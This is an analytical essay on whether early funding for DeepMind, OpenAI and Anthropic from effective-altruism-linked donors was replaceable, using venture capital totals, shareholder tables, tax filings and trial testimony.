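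AI's share of the world's venture capital rose from about 3% in 2012 to 15% in 2016 and more than 21% in 2020, according to ITIF (2022), a technology think tank that used OECD figures. In the OECD's newer data, the share was 30% in 2022. The exact shares are less clear than the upward trend, because some of the increase may come from companies starting to describe ordinary software as AI, but relabelling is unlikely to explain a tenfold rise.

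### The part that could reach a lab like Anthropic

Most of the companies in these totals had little in common with a research lab. In the OECD's earlier count, driverless vehicles and other transport technology attracted more AI venture capital than any other industry. A fund that invests in transport companies may have no partner who can judge a language model.

Companies that train large general models raised much less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) found nearly $100 billion of equity and debt across all the frontier AI companies in its data. That is about 6% of the AI Index totals for 2013 to 2024, which add up to about $1.6 trillion. The 6% is a ceiling on the share by the end of 2024, because Epoch AI's figure includes money from 2025, when OpenAI alone announced a $40 billion round. It also includes loans and, as Epoch AI's *AI Companies* explains, large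 secondary sales. The ceiling is rough because Epoch AI has no formal rule for choosing companies and leaves some out for lack of data.

Nearly all of that money went to labs with products or at least a working model. The OECD's figures for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) are a better guide to what a new lab could raise before ChatGPT. Venture funds put $2.8 billion into generative AI companies in 2022, about 2% of their AI investment. Over the past decade, roughly a quarter of AI venture money has gone to early-stage deals. If generative AI followed the same pattern, its early-stage companies received about $700 million in 2022. Some of those companies were selling applications rather than doing research.

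The OECD brief has no generative AI figure for 2021. If generative AI again received 2% of AI investment, the total was about $5 billion, and early-stage companies received perhaps $1.3 billion of it. The early-stage figure is probably too high, because early-stage deals took an unusually small share of AI investment in 2021. On these assumptions, Anthropic's $124 million Series A was about a tenth of all early-stage investment in generative AI. Another investor could have provided that money, but only by making one of the year's largest early-stage investments in the field.

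FTX's $500 million was 0.2% of all corporate investment in AI in 2022 and equal to 18% of that year's venture capital for generative AI, which the OECD puts at $2.8 billion. The second comparison is fairer, because the first includes buyers of driverless-car companies, who were not likely substitutes for FTX. But if the OECD's total includes Anthropic's Series B, it includes FTX's own money, and all other investors together contributed about $2.3 billion.

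The same estimate for the early 2010s is simpler but cruder. Vicarious raised $15 million in 2012 and $52 million in 2014, including ABB's investment. The 2014 amount was 13% of CB Insights' narrow total. Vicarious was the only company in CB Insights' top ten that was plainly a general research lab without a product, so a reasonable guess is that such labs could raise tens of millions of dollars a year from investors. By 2021 the amount was probably in the hundreds of millions. Both figures are guesses, and a few unreported rounds would change the first one a lot.

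### From a market total to one investment

A published funding total includes the deals investors made, but not the offers founders turned down or the money funds would have invested if asked. Suppose AI start-ups raise $300 million in a year, including $6 million that Ana puts into Larkspur. The published total is $300 million whether or not a venture fund was ready to take her place.

Knowing what the total would have been without Ana also wouldn't show whether Larkspur needed her money. Suppose her purchase pushed the fund out of Larkspur's round, and the fund bought shares in another AI company instead. Without her, the fund would have backed Larkspur, the other company would have gone without that investment, and the year's total would have been $294 million. That is lower by the $6 million she invested, even though Larkspur could have replaced all of it. Someone worried about how fast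 AI develops as a whole should care about that difference, but it is irrelevant to whether Larkspur needed Ana.

A small total can also have more than one explanation. Investors may have given general AI labs only a few hundred million dollars in 2021 because they disliked the idea, or because very few experienced teams were asking for money. If few teams were asking, a new team with a good record might have raised a large sum easily, as Jaan Tallinn believes Anthropic's founders could have. A large total can come from a handful of deals. The average AI venture deal in 2025 was $35.8 million, but the median was only $5 million, so even at the height of the boom a typical deal was far too small to pay for a frontier lab.

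The totals rule out some extreme claims, though we can't use them to tell whether a particular fund would have invested. Nobody could have raised $500 million for an AI lab from the investors of 2010, who put less than a tenth of that into all the AI start-ups CB Insights counted. By 2021 the money almost certainly existed, since $124 million was about 0.05% of the venture capital that the OECD counts as going to AI that year.

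Total investment in AI can fall while funding for generative AI rises. Stanford HAI estimates that private investment in AI fell from $113 billion in 2022 to $104 billion in 2023. Over the same period, the OECD estimates that venture capital for generative AI rose from $2.8 billion to $15.3 billion, because ChatGPT had come out in between. A lab looking for money in the spring of 2022 faced a falling market in which investors had not yet learned to value language models. If it had enough cash to wait a year, it would have found AI investment as a whole still falling, but more than five times as much money for generative AI companies.

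## DeepMind's backers, 2010 to 2014

DeepMind raised about £42 million (roughly $65 million) in three funding rounds before Google bought it. That is close to the total for Vicarious on CB Insights' list of the best-funded AI start-ups, so raising too little can't be the reason DeepMind is absent from that list.

| Round | When DeepMind issued the shares | Amount | Investors and new directors |
|---|---|---|---|
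| Series A | February 2011 | £2 million | Thiel's Founders Fund, whose partner Luke Nosek joined the board |
| Series B | December 2011 to February 2012 | £15 million | Tallinn, who also joined the board |
| Series C | 2013 | £25 million | Tallinn again; Bart Swanson, an American executive, joined the board in June |
| Sale | January 2014 | £400 million | Google |

The amounts come from *Two great recent startup stories*, a blog post that reconstructs DeepMind's table of shareholders. Companies House, the official register of British companies, confirms the dates of the first two rounds. DeepMind issued shares on 25 February 2011, then on 28 December 2011, 31 January 2012 and 24 February 2012. Later filings show that it was still issuing shares on 2 December 2013, less than two months before the sale.

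The register also fits Tallinn's statement that he missed the first round and invested only in the second and third. DeepMind reported his appointment as a director on 27 January 2012, the same day it reported the first Series B shares.

### How the founders reached Thiel

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had been a chess prodigy and games designer, founded DeepMind with Shane Legg, a researcher at University College London, and Mustafa Suleyman, an entrepreneur. In 2010 Hassabis and Legg went to the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, an annual conference about machines overtaking human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky hosted it and Thiel funded it, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. This account comes from the newsletter Millicosm's review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity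 Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind based on long interviews with Hassabis.

Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and chose chess as his "unique hook", as he put it in Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023). He talked to Thiel, a keen player, about the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same but have different strengths. Thiel invited him back, and the founders pitched their company the next day. Thiel invested about $2.25 million (£1.4 million at the exchange rate of the time), or about 70% of the first round.

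Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that there was "no plan B", because no other investor was crazy enough to back an AI start-up whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. *Two great recent startup stories* similarly reports that few venture firms would consider backing a company with such extravagant ambitions and no business plan.

Neither account gives the number of investors who refused, and there is no equivalent of Anjney Midha's 21 rejections for Anthropic. The only rejection Mallaby described in detail dates from the late 1990s, when Hassabis was raising money for a games company. A London financier took him to lunch, gave him too much to drink and offered him a job as a currency trader. A founder who spent a year preparing for one investor may not have asked many others. "Few venture firms would go near it" could mean that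 dozens refused, or that the founders expected refusals and didn't ask.

The price of the shares is better evidence. According to Mallaby, Thiel's money bought half the company, but the stake was probably somewhat smaller. Founders Fund ended up with 4.49 million shares and the three founders with 5.04 million between them, so unless the fund sold shares or the founders acquired more, it can't have held over 47% after the first round. Even at 47%, the deal valued DeepMind at only about $5 million. Hassabis had only just met Thiel, so he more likely accepted this low price because he had no other bidder than as a favour to a trusted friend. The low price in Anthropic's Series A may have been such a favour.

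Some of the difficulty came from the founders' insistence on London. Thiel wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, and Hassabis recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States before. Vicarious started in California the same year and found more than one backer for its early rounds, so DeepMind might have found it easier to raise money there.

### Who owned the company when Google bought it

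Pulse published these shareholdings from the company's annual return, except for Tallinn's, which is his own estimate.

| Holder | Shares | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% |
| Elon Musk (through a trust) | 505,051 | 3.1% |
| Jaan Tallinn (through his fund) | about 164,000 | about 1% |
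| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% |
| Everyone else | about 6.2 million | about 38% |

Founders Fund owned more than any one founder but less than the three together, who had 31% and always held a majority on the board. The remaining 38% matters for the replacement argument, because it includes investors with no known ties to people worried about AI. MrWeb named Horizons Ventures, a Hong Kong venture firm, as a shareholder. City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* also mentioned Nick D'Aloisio, a young app developer who then worked at Yahoo. (Some of the 38% presumably belonged to staff.)

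None of DeepMind's money was EA-linked on the narrowest definition. Organised effective altruism barely existed in 2010, and the movement took its name only at the end of 2011, when DeepMind was already raising its second round. Yudkowsky's circle called themselves rationalists, and LittleSis says they became known as effective altruists only "in later years". People who say effective altruists funded DeepMind are applying a later name to an earlier, somewhat different group.

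Counting Tallinn brings the EA-linked stake to about 1% of the shares. He presumably paid less than the £4 million his shares sold for, so he supplied less than a tenth of the £40 million that DeepMind raised in the two rounds he joined. Adding Musk and Thiel brings the total to 31% of the company, but other people still held more than half of the shares that the founders didn't own.

Deciding whether to add Thiel is harder for DeepMind than for most of his investments. He sat beside Yudkowsky on a panel at the Singularity Summit in 2009, the year before he met Hassabis. The New Atlantis reported him saying that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board with it and "save the world". According to Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Yudkowsky strongly influenced Thiel's early investments in AI.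 Thiel, who wrote the first cheque, was therefore close to the community that worried about AI, but his partners at Founders Fund wanted what venture capitalists usually want.

### Thiel stops investing and the buyers arrive

By late 2012 Thiel would not put more money into DeepMind. According to a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, he had been comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in AI, but now he found the company too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer found "too mainstream" a bizarre complaint for 2012. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby agreed that Thiel's partners had come to think DeepMind was not a great idea, but he emphasized that they wanted to know where the product was. He said Hassabis would respond by asking why they wanted a product when this was the biggest invention in history.

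Both accounts may be right. If the shares had become too expensive for Thiel, other people were willing to pay the higher price. If his partners stopped because DeepMind had no product, other venture firms might have stopped for the same reason.

DeepMind then raised £25 million in 2013, its largest round and more than the first two combined. This round is the closest thing in DeepMind's history to a direct test of the replacement argument. The largest outside shareholder refused to pay more, and within about a year the lab had raised the money elsewhere, so Thiel was replaceable by 2013. The test is weaker if Founders Fund bought some of the new shares.

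However, the investors of 2013 may have been betting on a quick sale. Google had already tried and failed to buy DeepMind in 2012, according to a Forbes report that MrWeb cited. An investor who knew this could buy shares without believing in general intelligence, because Google might soon pay more for them. That investment would still keep the lab running, but it isn't evidence that investors would have paid for many more years of research.

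DeepMind had enough money at first, but money gradually became uncomfortably tight, according to the LessWrong review, and Hassabis disliked spending his time on fundraising. Google co-founder Larry Page was interested in DeepMind partly because his father had worked on early AI. Musk may have added to that interest by boasting to him about owning a stake in the company.

Hassabis went to dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house to put pressure on Google. Zuckerberg told him that AI was amazing and would be central to Facebook. When Hassabis brought up augmented reality and 3D printing about an hour later, Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic. Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg didn't see why AI mattered more than other technologies. He turned down Facebook's offer, though it was higher than Google's.

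Musk made a bid too. Hassabis pointed out that Musk had no serious computing power at the time, whereas Google could credibly promise plenty. It was also doubtful that Musk could raise enough money without Thiel's support. The LessWrong reviewer thinks OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that a lab could raise enough money independently, though with difficulty. Both labs raised most of their money years later, in a far larger market, so this is weak evidence about 2014.

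Under Google, DeepMind grew from fewer than 100 people to more than 500. In 2015 alone it lost £54.3 million, as Pulse reported from its accounts, and that is more than all its investors had put in before the sale. Mallaby says Google's spending on the lab eventually reached nearly a billion dollars a year. So from 2014 onwards a large technology company was paying for DeepMind, as the replacement argument would predict, and the dispute is about the three years before that.

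### What DeepMind could have done without

The effect of Tallinn's money is the easiest to judge. He invested when DeepMind already had a lead investor, a staff and a £15 million round under way, and he supplied a small part of that round. If he had declined and nobody had replaced him, the second and third rounds would have raised perhaps £37 million instead of £40 million. The shortfall might have brought the sale to Google forward slightly, but it would not have stopped the lab.

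Jaan Tallinn's investment doesn't easily explain his seat on the board, since investors with 1% of a company rarely get one. The founders may have valued his experience at Skype or his views on the dangers of AI. Either way, he was probably harder to replace as a director than as an investor, which fits his stated aim of gaining a voice in AI companies.

Thiel's first cheque is the strongest case for dependence. It was small, less than 4% of the £42 million, but nobody has identified another investor who was ready to write it. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, also led an early round at Vicarious, so the two best-known attempts to build general intelligence in 2010 both relied on it. If many other investors had been interested, the two labs would probably have had different backers. Dustin Moskovitz, the other prominent early investor in Vicarious, might have funded DeepMind if Thiel had refused.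 If so, the most likely substitute for Thiel was someone with closer ties to effective altruism than he had, not an ordinary venture capitalist.

Still, a refusal from Thiel would probably have delayed DeepMind rather than prevented it. The founders had no large staff to pay in 2010, unlike Larkspur, which had two months of cash left. Legg had a university research post. Hassabis seems very unlikely to have given up because one investor said no. He had earned a good deal from a hit computer game in his teens, and had already started one company when London had almost no venture capital. At about 17 he had turned down an offer worth more than a million dollars in today's money because he wanted to study computer science.

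Hassabis and Legg could have stayed in academia. Universities would have paid their salaries and let them publish, but would probably not have funded a team of dozens working on one goal. They could also have gone to a company, though Hinton and his students held their auction only after producing a striking result. By the time Google wanted DeepMind in 2012, DeepMind's investors had paid for a team and nearly two years of work. Google might have offered much less for three founders with a plan.

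A third possibility is that the founders would have kept looking for money and started later, or earned some from games in the meantime. Vicarious raised $15 million without a product in the second half of 2012, so a delay of one to two years seems a reasonable guess. By then DeepMind might have raised just as much money, and more easily, but ended up with a weaker team, because it hired many of its deep-learning experts before Google, Facebook and Baidu were all competing for them.

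The community's introductions fall somewhere between Thiel's cheque and Tallinn's. Yudkowsky's introduction was convenient but probably not essential. Hassabis had been planning to approach Thiel for a year, and Thiel was a regular at the summit, so another guest could have introduced them or Hassabis could have introduced himself. The conference mattered more, because it gave Hassabis, a neuroscientist in London, a chance to meet one of the few rich people who took artificial general intelligence seriously. But Thiel was paying for the conference, so the community was partly introducing DeepMind to someone who already funded the community.

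Its ideas probably mattered most. Hagey reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and influenced Thiel. Without those ideas, Thiel might have seen DeepMind as his partners later did, as a company with no product. This supports Oliver Habryka's claim that the people who worried about AI helped to create the lab, though they did so through persuasion, which cost very little money.

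If Thiel's investment brought DeepMind forward by a year or two, it may also have affected when OpenAI started. Musk met Hassabis because Thiel had funded them both. Musk told Hassabis that colonising Mars was the most important project in the world, since people could go there if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that his AI could build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to work on AI too. He tried to buy DeepMind, failed, and in 2015 joined Sam Altman in setting up OpenAI as a rival.

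## OpenAI's donors and the $30 million grant

OpenAI announced in December 2015 that its backers had committed $1 billion. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023) added up the figures in OpenAI's tax filings and found that it had received $133.2 million in donations by the end of 2021, or 13% of the pledge. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was 23% of those donations, though it would have been 3% of the full $1 billion.

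The $1 billion figure was Musk's idea. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of his co-founders, had planned to raise $100 million. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk told them to name a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." If he had kept that promise, he would have replaced any missing gift until the total reached $1 billion. Open Philanthropy's grant would therefore have saved him $30 million and left OpenAI's budget unchanged.

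Several of the other backers gave little or nothing. YC Research, a non-profit that grew out of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, never donated, and TechCrunch found no record of a gift from Peter Thiel. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a live blog of a later trial, Brockman wrote to Yahoo's chief executive that he was donating $100,000 but didn't make the donation.

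OpenAI recorded $13,784,637 in donations for 2016. Altman had lent the lab $3.75 million to get it started and then forgave the debt, a gift of $3,784,637 with interest. The remaining $10 million is exactly the amount Musk's foundation sent that year through another non-profit. So Altman and Musk apparently supplied all of the donations OpenAI recorded in its first full year.

### Musk's $38 million

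Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. The trial in the spring of 2026 made much of the lab's early finances public. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed Musk on the $1 billion, he replied that "in strict monetary terms" he had contributed $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He said he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that "without me, it would not exist". PBS reports that he contributed the $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. The total includes rent on OpenAI's office, so it isn't fully comparable with the donations in the tax filings.

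Altman had told Musk much the same thing in a text in February 2023, as Fortune (2026) reported: "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you." He was trying to calm a quarrel, so he may have exaggerated. But he also told the court that Musk had been a "critical contributor", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), even though he had good reason by then to play down Musk's part.

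A nine-member advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had needed him.

The 2016 figures make Musk's claim plausible. He gave almost three quarters of the donations in a year when OpenAI had few results to show, and his name probably attracted staff and other donors. Still, the lab spent only $11.2 million that year. Several of the other people it had named as backers could have afforded $10 million, so Altman could have asked them if Musk had said no at the start.

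Open Philanthropy's grant came 15 months after OpenAI's launch, so it can't have played the same role. Combining the two donors' contributions makes sense only if Musk counts as EA-linked. EA-linked money then rises from $30 million to $68 million, roughly half of what OpenAI received as a non-profit.

### How much of the budget the grant covered

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. In response, Open Philanthropy proposed the larger grant, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Open Philanthropy wrote that it often hesitates to provide too much of an organisation's funding, but was comfortable with its share in this case because OpenAI had other revenue.

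The tax filings show that proportion. The donation and spending figures below come from ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, and the computing bills come from TechCrunch, which also reports that Open Philanthropy paid $10 million a year from 2017 to 2019.

| Year | Donations | Spending | Cloud computing | $10 million as a share of donations | $10 million as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.3 million | No grant yet | No grant yet |
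| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.9 million | 30% | 35% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $30.6 million | 20% | 19% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | Not comparable | Not available | 30% | Not comparable |

(OpenAI launched a for-profit arm in March 2019, and the non-profit's own spending fell to $3.3 million that year, so the filing no longer shows what the whole lab cost.)

The grant paid for about a third of OpenAI's work in 2017 and a fifth in 2018. At the 2018 rate of spending, the full $30 million would have lasted about seven months.

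The yearly shares are less certain than the total, because the payments reported for 2019 don't add up. TechCrunch reports a $30 million gift that year from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for donors who may stay anonymous. Together with Open Philanthropy's last $10 million, also dated to 2019, this exceeds the $33.6 million OpenAI recorded. *Schedule O*, a note attached to OpenAI's 2018 tax return, may explain the difference. It lists a $20 million pledge from an unnamed donor, made in 2017 and received in 2018. If this was the rest of Open Philanthropy's grant, the last $10 million arrived in 2018 instead of 2019. The 2019 figures would then add up, and Open Philanthropy would have supplied 40% of donations in 2018 instead of 20%. This is a guess, but it would make the grant more important in the year when OpenAI was shortest of money.

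### After Musk stopped paying

In March 2017, when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, OpenAI looked financially secure. Musk was giving $5 million a quarter and had promised to cover any shortfall. Then the founders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise, and began to discuss a for-profit company. Musk wanted to own a majority of it, control its board at first, and be chief executive, but the others refused. He withheld his donations during the talks and left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

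OpenAI ended 2017 with $10.5 million in assets. Without Open Philanthropy's first payment, and with nothing in its place, it would have had about $500,000, less than a week's spending at its 2018 rate. This is the best evidence for Remmelt Ellen's claim that the grant kept OpenAI afloat after Musk left.

Altman's testimony also suggests that other donors would have had little reason to give more if Open Philanthropy had given less. He said OpenAI was running "on a shoestring" with an extremely short runway, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The lab wanted to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million. With that shortfall, it was presumably already asking everyone it could, unlike the American charities that cut back their fundraising after winning a grant.

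Altman had an interest in describing the lab as desperate, because his defence depended on showing that donations could never have paid for its plans. Musk's lawyer objected that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported Altman's reply that he did not believe he could get $200 billion into a non-profit through philanthropy. Neither remark is much help in assessing the $30 million grant. The tax filings confirm Altman's total for 2018, so there is evidence for the shortfall besides his word, but he is the only source for the $100 million target.

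Other evidence suggests that OpenAI would have survived. By OpenAI's own account, Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and operations when Musk withheld his money. Hoffman's foundation gave about $11 million in all, and then invested $50 million in the for-profit arm, more than the whole Open Philanthropy grant. TechCrunch dates the investment to 2018, when the board approved the new arm, several months before OpenAI announced it.

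OpenAI could also have cut its spending, which rose by $22.9 million between 2017 and 2018. Cloud computing accounted for $22.7 million of that increase. With $10 million less in 2018, OpenAI could still have spent more than twice as much on computing as the year before. That money probably affected how many large experiments OpenAI ran more than whether it stayed open.

Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, donated to OpenAI in 2018. The size of its donation is unpublished, but the gift brings the EA-linked money in OpenAI to somewhat more than $30 million, even by the narrowest definition.

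### What the main donor thinks would have happened

In March 2023 someone on the EA Forum asked what Open Philanthropy had done with its seat on OpenAI's board. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, replied that critics seemed to assume OpenAI might not have existed without it. After reviewing some of the correspondence from 2016 and talking to Holden Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%".

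He is surely right about that, since OpenAI had already started. He guessed that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run out of money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit arm and raised its next round before 2019. He thought the first donors might also have promised more.

The second possibility looks weak after the trial. The first donors had already promised $1 billion, but OpenAI lacked the cash. Musk, the largest of them, stopped giving within months of the grant, for reasons unrelated to Open Philanthropy. Hoffman gave more when OpenAI needed it and might have given even more, but he was only one of nine donors.

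Another participant in the discussion took the board seat as a sign that OpenAI lacked easier ways to get the money, since giving one up seemed like a big concession. Moskovitz answered that young companies normally offer seats to their major investors. He remembered Altman's approach as more an invitation to join in, with "no worries if not", than a sales pitch. Asked whether OpenAI would have found a roughly equal investment elsewhere, he said yes. He hoped that taking part had slowed AI down, and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped things up.

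Altman's attitude in early 2017 shows how much he thought he needed the money, but he could not have known that Musk would stop paying. A grant can look replaceable when it is made and turn out to be hard to replace a year later. Moskovitz's recollection is good evidence of what Open Philanthropy should have expected, allowing for his interest in the answer, but the accounts for 2017 and 2018 are better evidence of what the money did.

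### Drawing balls from an urn

A third participant accepted that OpenAI would have existed but doubted that it would have succeeded. They thought its success depended on whether it could produce something impressive enough to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion before OpenAI ran out of money. Frontier research is unpredictable. When an expensive experiment fails, researchers have to decide whether to adjust it and try again or give up, and their decision may depend on how much money they have left.

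The participant compared such research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a winning ball, meaning a model that amazes investors. With *n* million dollars, the chance of at least one winner is

*1 − 0.99ⁿ*

OpenAI received about $130 million in donations up to the end of 2019, which gives a 73% chance. Without the $30 million grant, the chance would be 63%, or 69% if other donors had replaced half of it. The 1% figure is invented, and not all the money went on experiments, so these numbers only illustrate how a grant could matter a good deal without being essential.

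The participant conceded that the effect would be small if OpenAI could have drawn on much more money anyway. This follows from the formula, which puts the chance of success above 99.99% with or without Open Philanthropy if OpenAI had the promised $1 billion. So the strength of the urn argument depends on whether the $1 billion was really available, and most of it never arrived.

Moskovitz, who did not have the trial evidence in 2023, pointed to the pledge as money that OpenAI could probably have drawn on. He also had an answer that doesn't depend on the pledge. If the $30 million mattered, he wrote, then without it OpenAI would have needed to raise $30 million, not $1 billion, at any valuation when its cash ran low. The model needed to raise that sum could be much less impressive than the one that won over Microsoft. He had watched many funding rounds as a board member at Vicarious, where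 raising money took someone getting excited about the story, plus some smaller milestones along the way.

This is a good reply, because the urn has only winning and losing balls, whereas real research produces many results in between. Hoffman's $50 million is the kind of bridge Moskovitz had in mind. Vinod Khosla, the venture capitalist who also backed Vicarious, is another example. *'He wanted to be CEO'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Khosla's claim that Musk's bid for control led to Khosla's own major investment in OpenAI. So at least one conventional investor was willing to invest after the largest donor had left.

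OpenAI would have had to negotiate bridge funding from a weaker position, though. It had no shares to sell in 2017, and the founders were still arguing about who would control the company that would issue them. Altman testified that the first sale of shares brought in far less than OpenAI wanted. If it had needed the money a year earlier, it would have had less to show investors and no agreed structure.

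### Microsoft's two decisions

Microsoft had the chance to pay for much of OpenAI's work in 2017 and declined. That August, OpenAI's software beat top players at the video game Dota 2. Altman testified that this success convinced the founders they needed much more computing power. He asked Microsoft for discounts on its Azure cloud service worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Sherwood News. Microsoft executive Jason Zander told the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter". Zander liked the publicity that Altman and Musk would bring but would not "take a complete bath" for it, as GeekWire reported from internal emails.

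OpenAI went to Google instead, and in February 2018 agreed to spend at least $63 million there over two years. It had spent that money by the summer of 2019. That July, Microsoft invested about $1 billion in OpenAI's for-profit arm, matching the sum OpenAI had announced in donations in 2015. TechCrunch reported that roughly half of the investment was credit for Azure, but Altman told Fortune (2019) that it was cash. The investment was more than seven times the total OpenAI raised in donations up to 2021.

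Believers in the urn argument can cite Microsoft's change of mind. Microsoft turned OpenAI down when it had a game-playing program and invested after it had a language model. Bill Gates's reaction fits this, since the enlarged GPT-2 persuaded him after the games had not.

But the two offers also differed, because in 2017 OpenAI was asking a supplier for an enormous discount and could offer little except publicity, while in 2019 it was selling a stake in a company. Sherwood News also reads the emails as showing that Microsoft was unimpressed by OpenAI's early work and invested to keep OpenAI away from Amazon. If so, the research was not Microsoft's only reason to invest, and Amazon might have paid if Microsoft had not.

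The urn argument is right that researchers could not have known in 2017 which project would turn out to be valuable. Dota 2 used a large part of the computing budget and did little to impress Gates, though it taught the founders to spend more on computing. A poorer OpenAI might have shrunk the Dota project and kept its language research, or it might have kept Dota, which was producing headlines, and dropped the language research that later mattered most.

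Moskovitz is probably right that OpenAI would have survived without the $30 million, given Hoffman's support. But his critics are probably right that the grant sped up its work, because the failed fundraising of 2018 makes it unlikely that other donors would have replaced the whole sum on time. If nobody had replaced any of it, OpenAI would have lost about seven months of spending at the 2018 rate. If early investors had replaced half or more, a reasonable guess is that its research would have been delayed by one to four months. Microsoft would then have seen the enlarged GPT-2 somewhat later, or invested on terms more favorable to itself.

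Moskovitz's own account also implies that the grant changed what kind of lab OpenAI was. If it postponed the for-profit arm, the founders answered to donors rather than shareholders for several more months. Without the grant, the replacement money would probably have come from people who wanted a return.

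## Anthropic's first funding round in 2021

Dario Amodei left OpenAI, where he was vice-president of research, at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined the siblings, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Anthropic announced its $124 million Series A on 28 May 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the round, joined by James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt and unnamed others. The company planned to spend the money on research that needed a lot of computing power and on building prototypes.

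### The price and the shares

The Financial Times headlined its story "Rebel AI group raises record cash", according to the EA Forum. The newspaper worked out from a company filing that the round valued Anthropic at $845 million. The investors bought 14.7% of the company if that figure includes the new cash, or 12.8% if it doesn't.

Founders with few offers usually have to sell a larger share of their company than Anthropic's founders did. DeepMind's founders sold nearly half of theirs to Peter Thiel's firm in 2011 for about $2.25 million. Anthropic's $845 million valuation was about a fifth of the $4 billion reported for its Series B a year later, but it was high for a company a few months old with nothing to sell, so the founders don't look desperate. However, investors who share a company's aims may pay generously even when nobody is bidding against them, so the valuation doesn't prove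 that a venture firm would have invested. It also makes it harder to believe Tallinn's remark that venture firms might have offered a better one.

The investors' individual contributions are unpublished, but Schmidt's can be roughly estimated. *Eric Schmidt Joined Anthropic's $124 Million Series A in 2021* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Bloomberg put his stake at about 1% in October 2026, and that Anthropic has not confirmed the figure. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth around $1.1 trillion, at about $85 a share, the day after it listed on the stock market. That implies about 13 billion shares, of which Schmidt would own about 130 million. Each of the seven co-founders owned about 240 million.

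Later rounds dilute all existing owners in the same proportion, so the ratio between Schmidt's stake and the founders' can help estimate how much he invested in 2021. If the founders together owned 60% of Anthropic just after the Series A and have kept nearly all their shares, Schmidt would have owned about 4.6% at that point and paid roughly $39 million for it, almost a third of the round. If the founders have since sold or given away half their shares, the estimate falls to about $19 million. It falls further if he bought some of his shares later.

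Even by the lower figure, a sizeable part of the first round came from Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google with no strong ties to effective altruism. Innovation Endeavors, a venture firm he co-founded, may also have invested. StartupIntros' *Series A funding round for Anthropic raising $120M in May 2021* (2021) lists it among 17 investors. This is weak evidence, because databases like this one often assign investors to the wrong round. But it is compatible with the summary of Anjney Midha's interview in Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, according to which "almost no" venture firms invested in the first round.

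### Demis Hassabis's stake

In May 2026 the Financial Times' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis emerges as early Anthropic investor* reported that Hassabis had also put his own money into Anthropic early on. The article cited people familiar with the matter and called him an angel investor, meaning an individual who buys shares in a young company, but did not give the amount or the round.

He could hardly have funded the whole $124 million Series A himself. At the price Google paid for DeepMind, his shares in it were worth about £84 million before tax, enough for him to invest a few million pounds. Angel investors often put in much less than that. Anjney Midha's profile on Signal, a database of investors, lists his usual range as $5,000 to $50,000.

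Hassabis's investment is more useful as evidence about the founders. He ran a rival lab and could judge their research better than almost any venture capitalist. If he thought Anthropic was worth backing, other people with technical knowledge and more money might have agreed. He and Schmidt also invested in Inflection, which Hassabis's DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman started in 2022. Both were therefore willing to back a new AI lab without Tallinn leading the round, which makes it more likely that they would have backed Anthropic without him.

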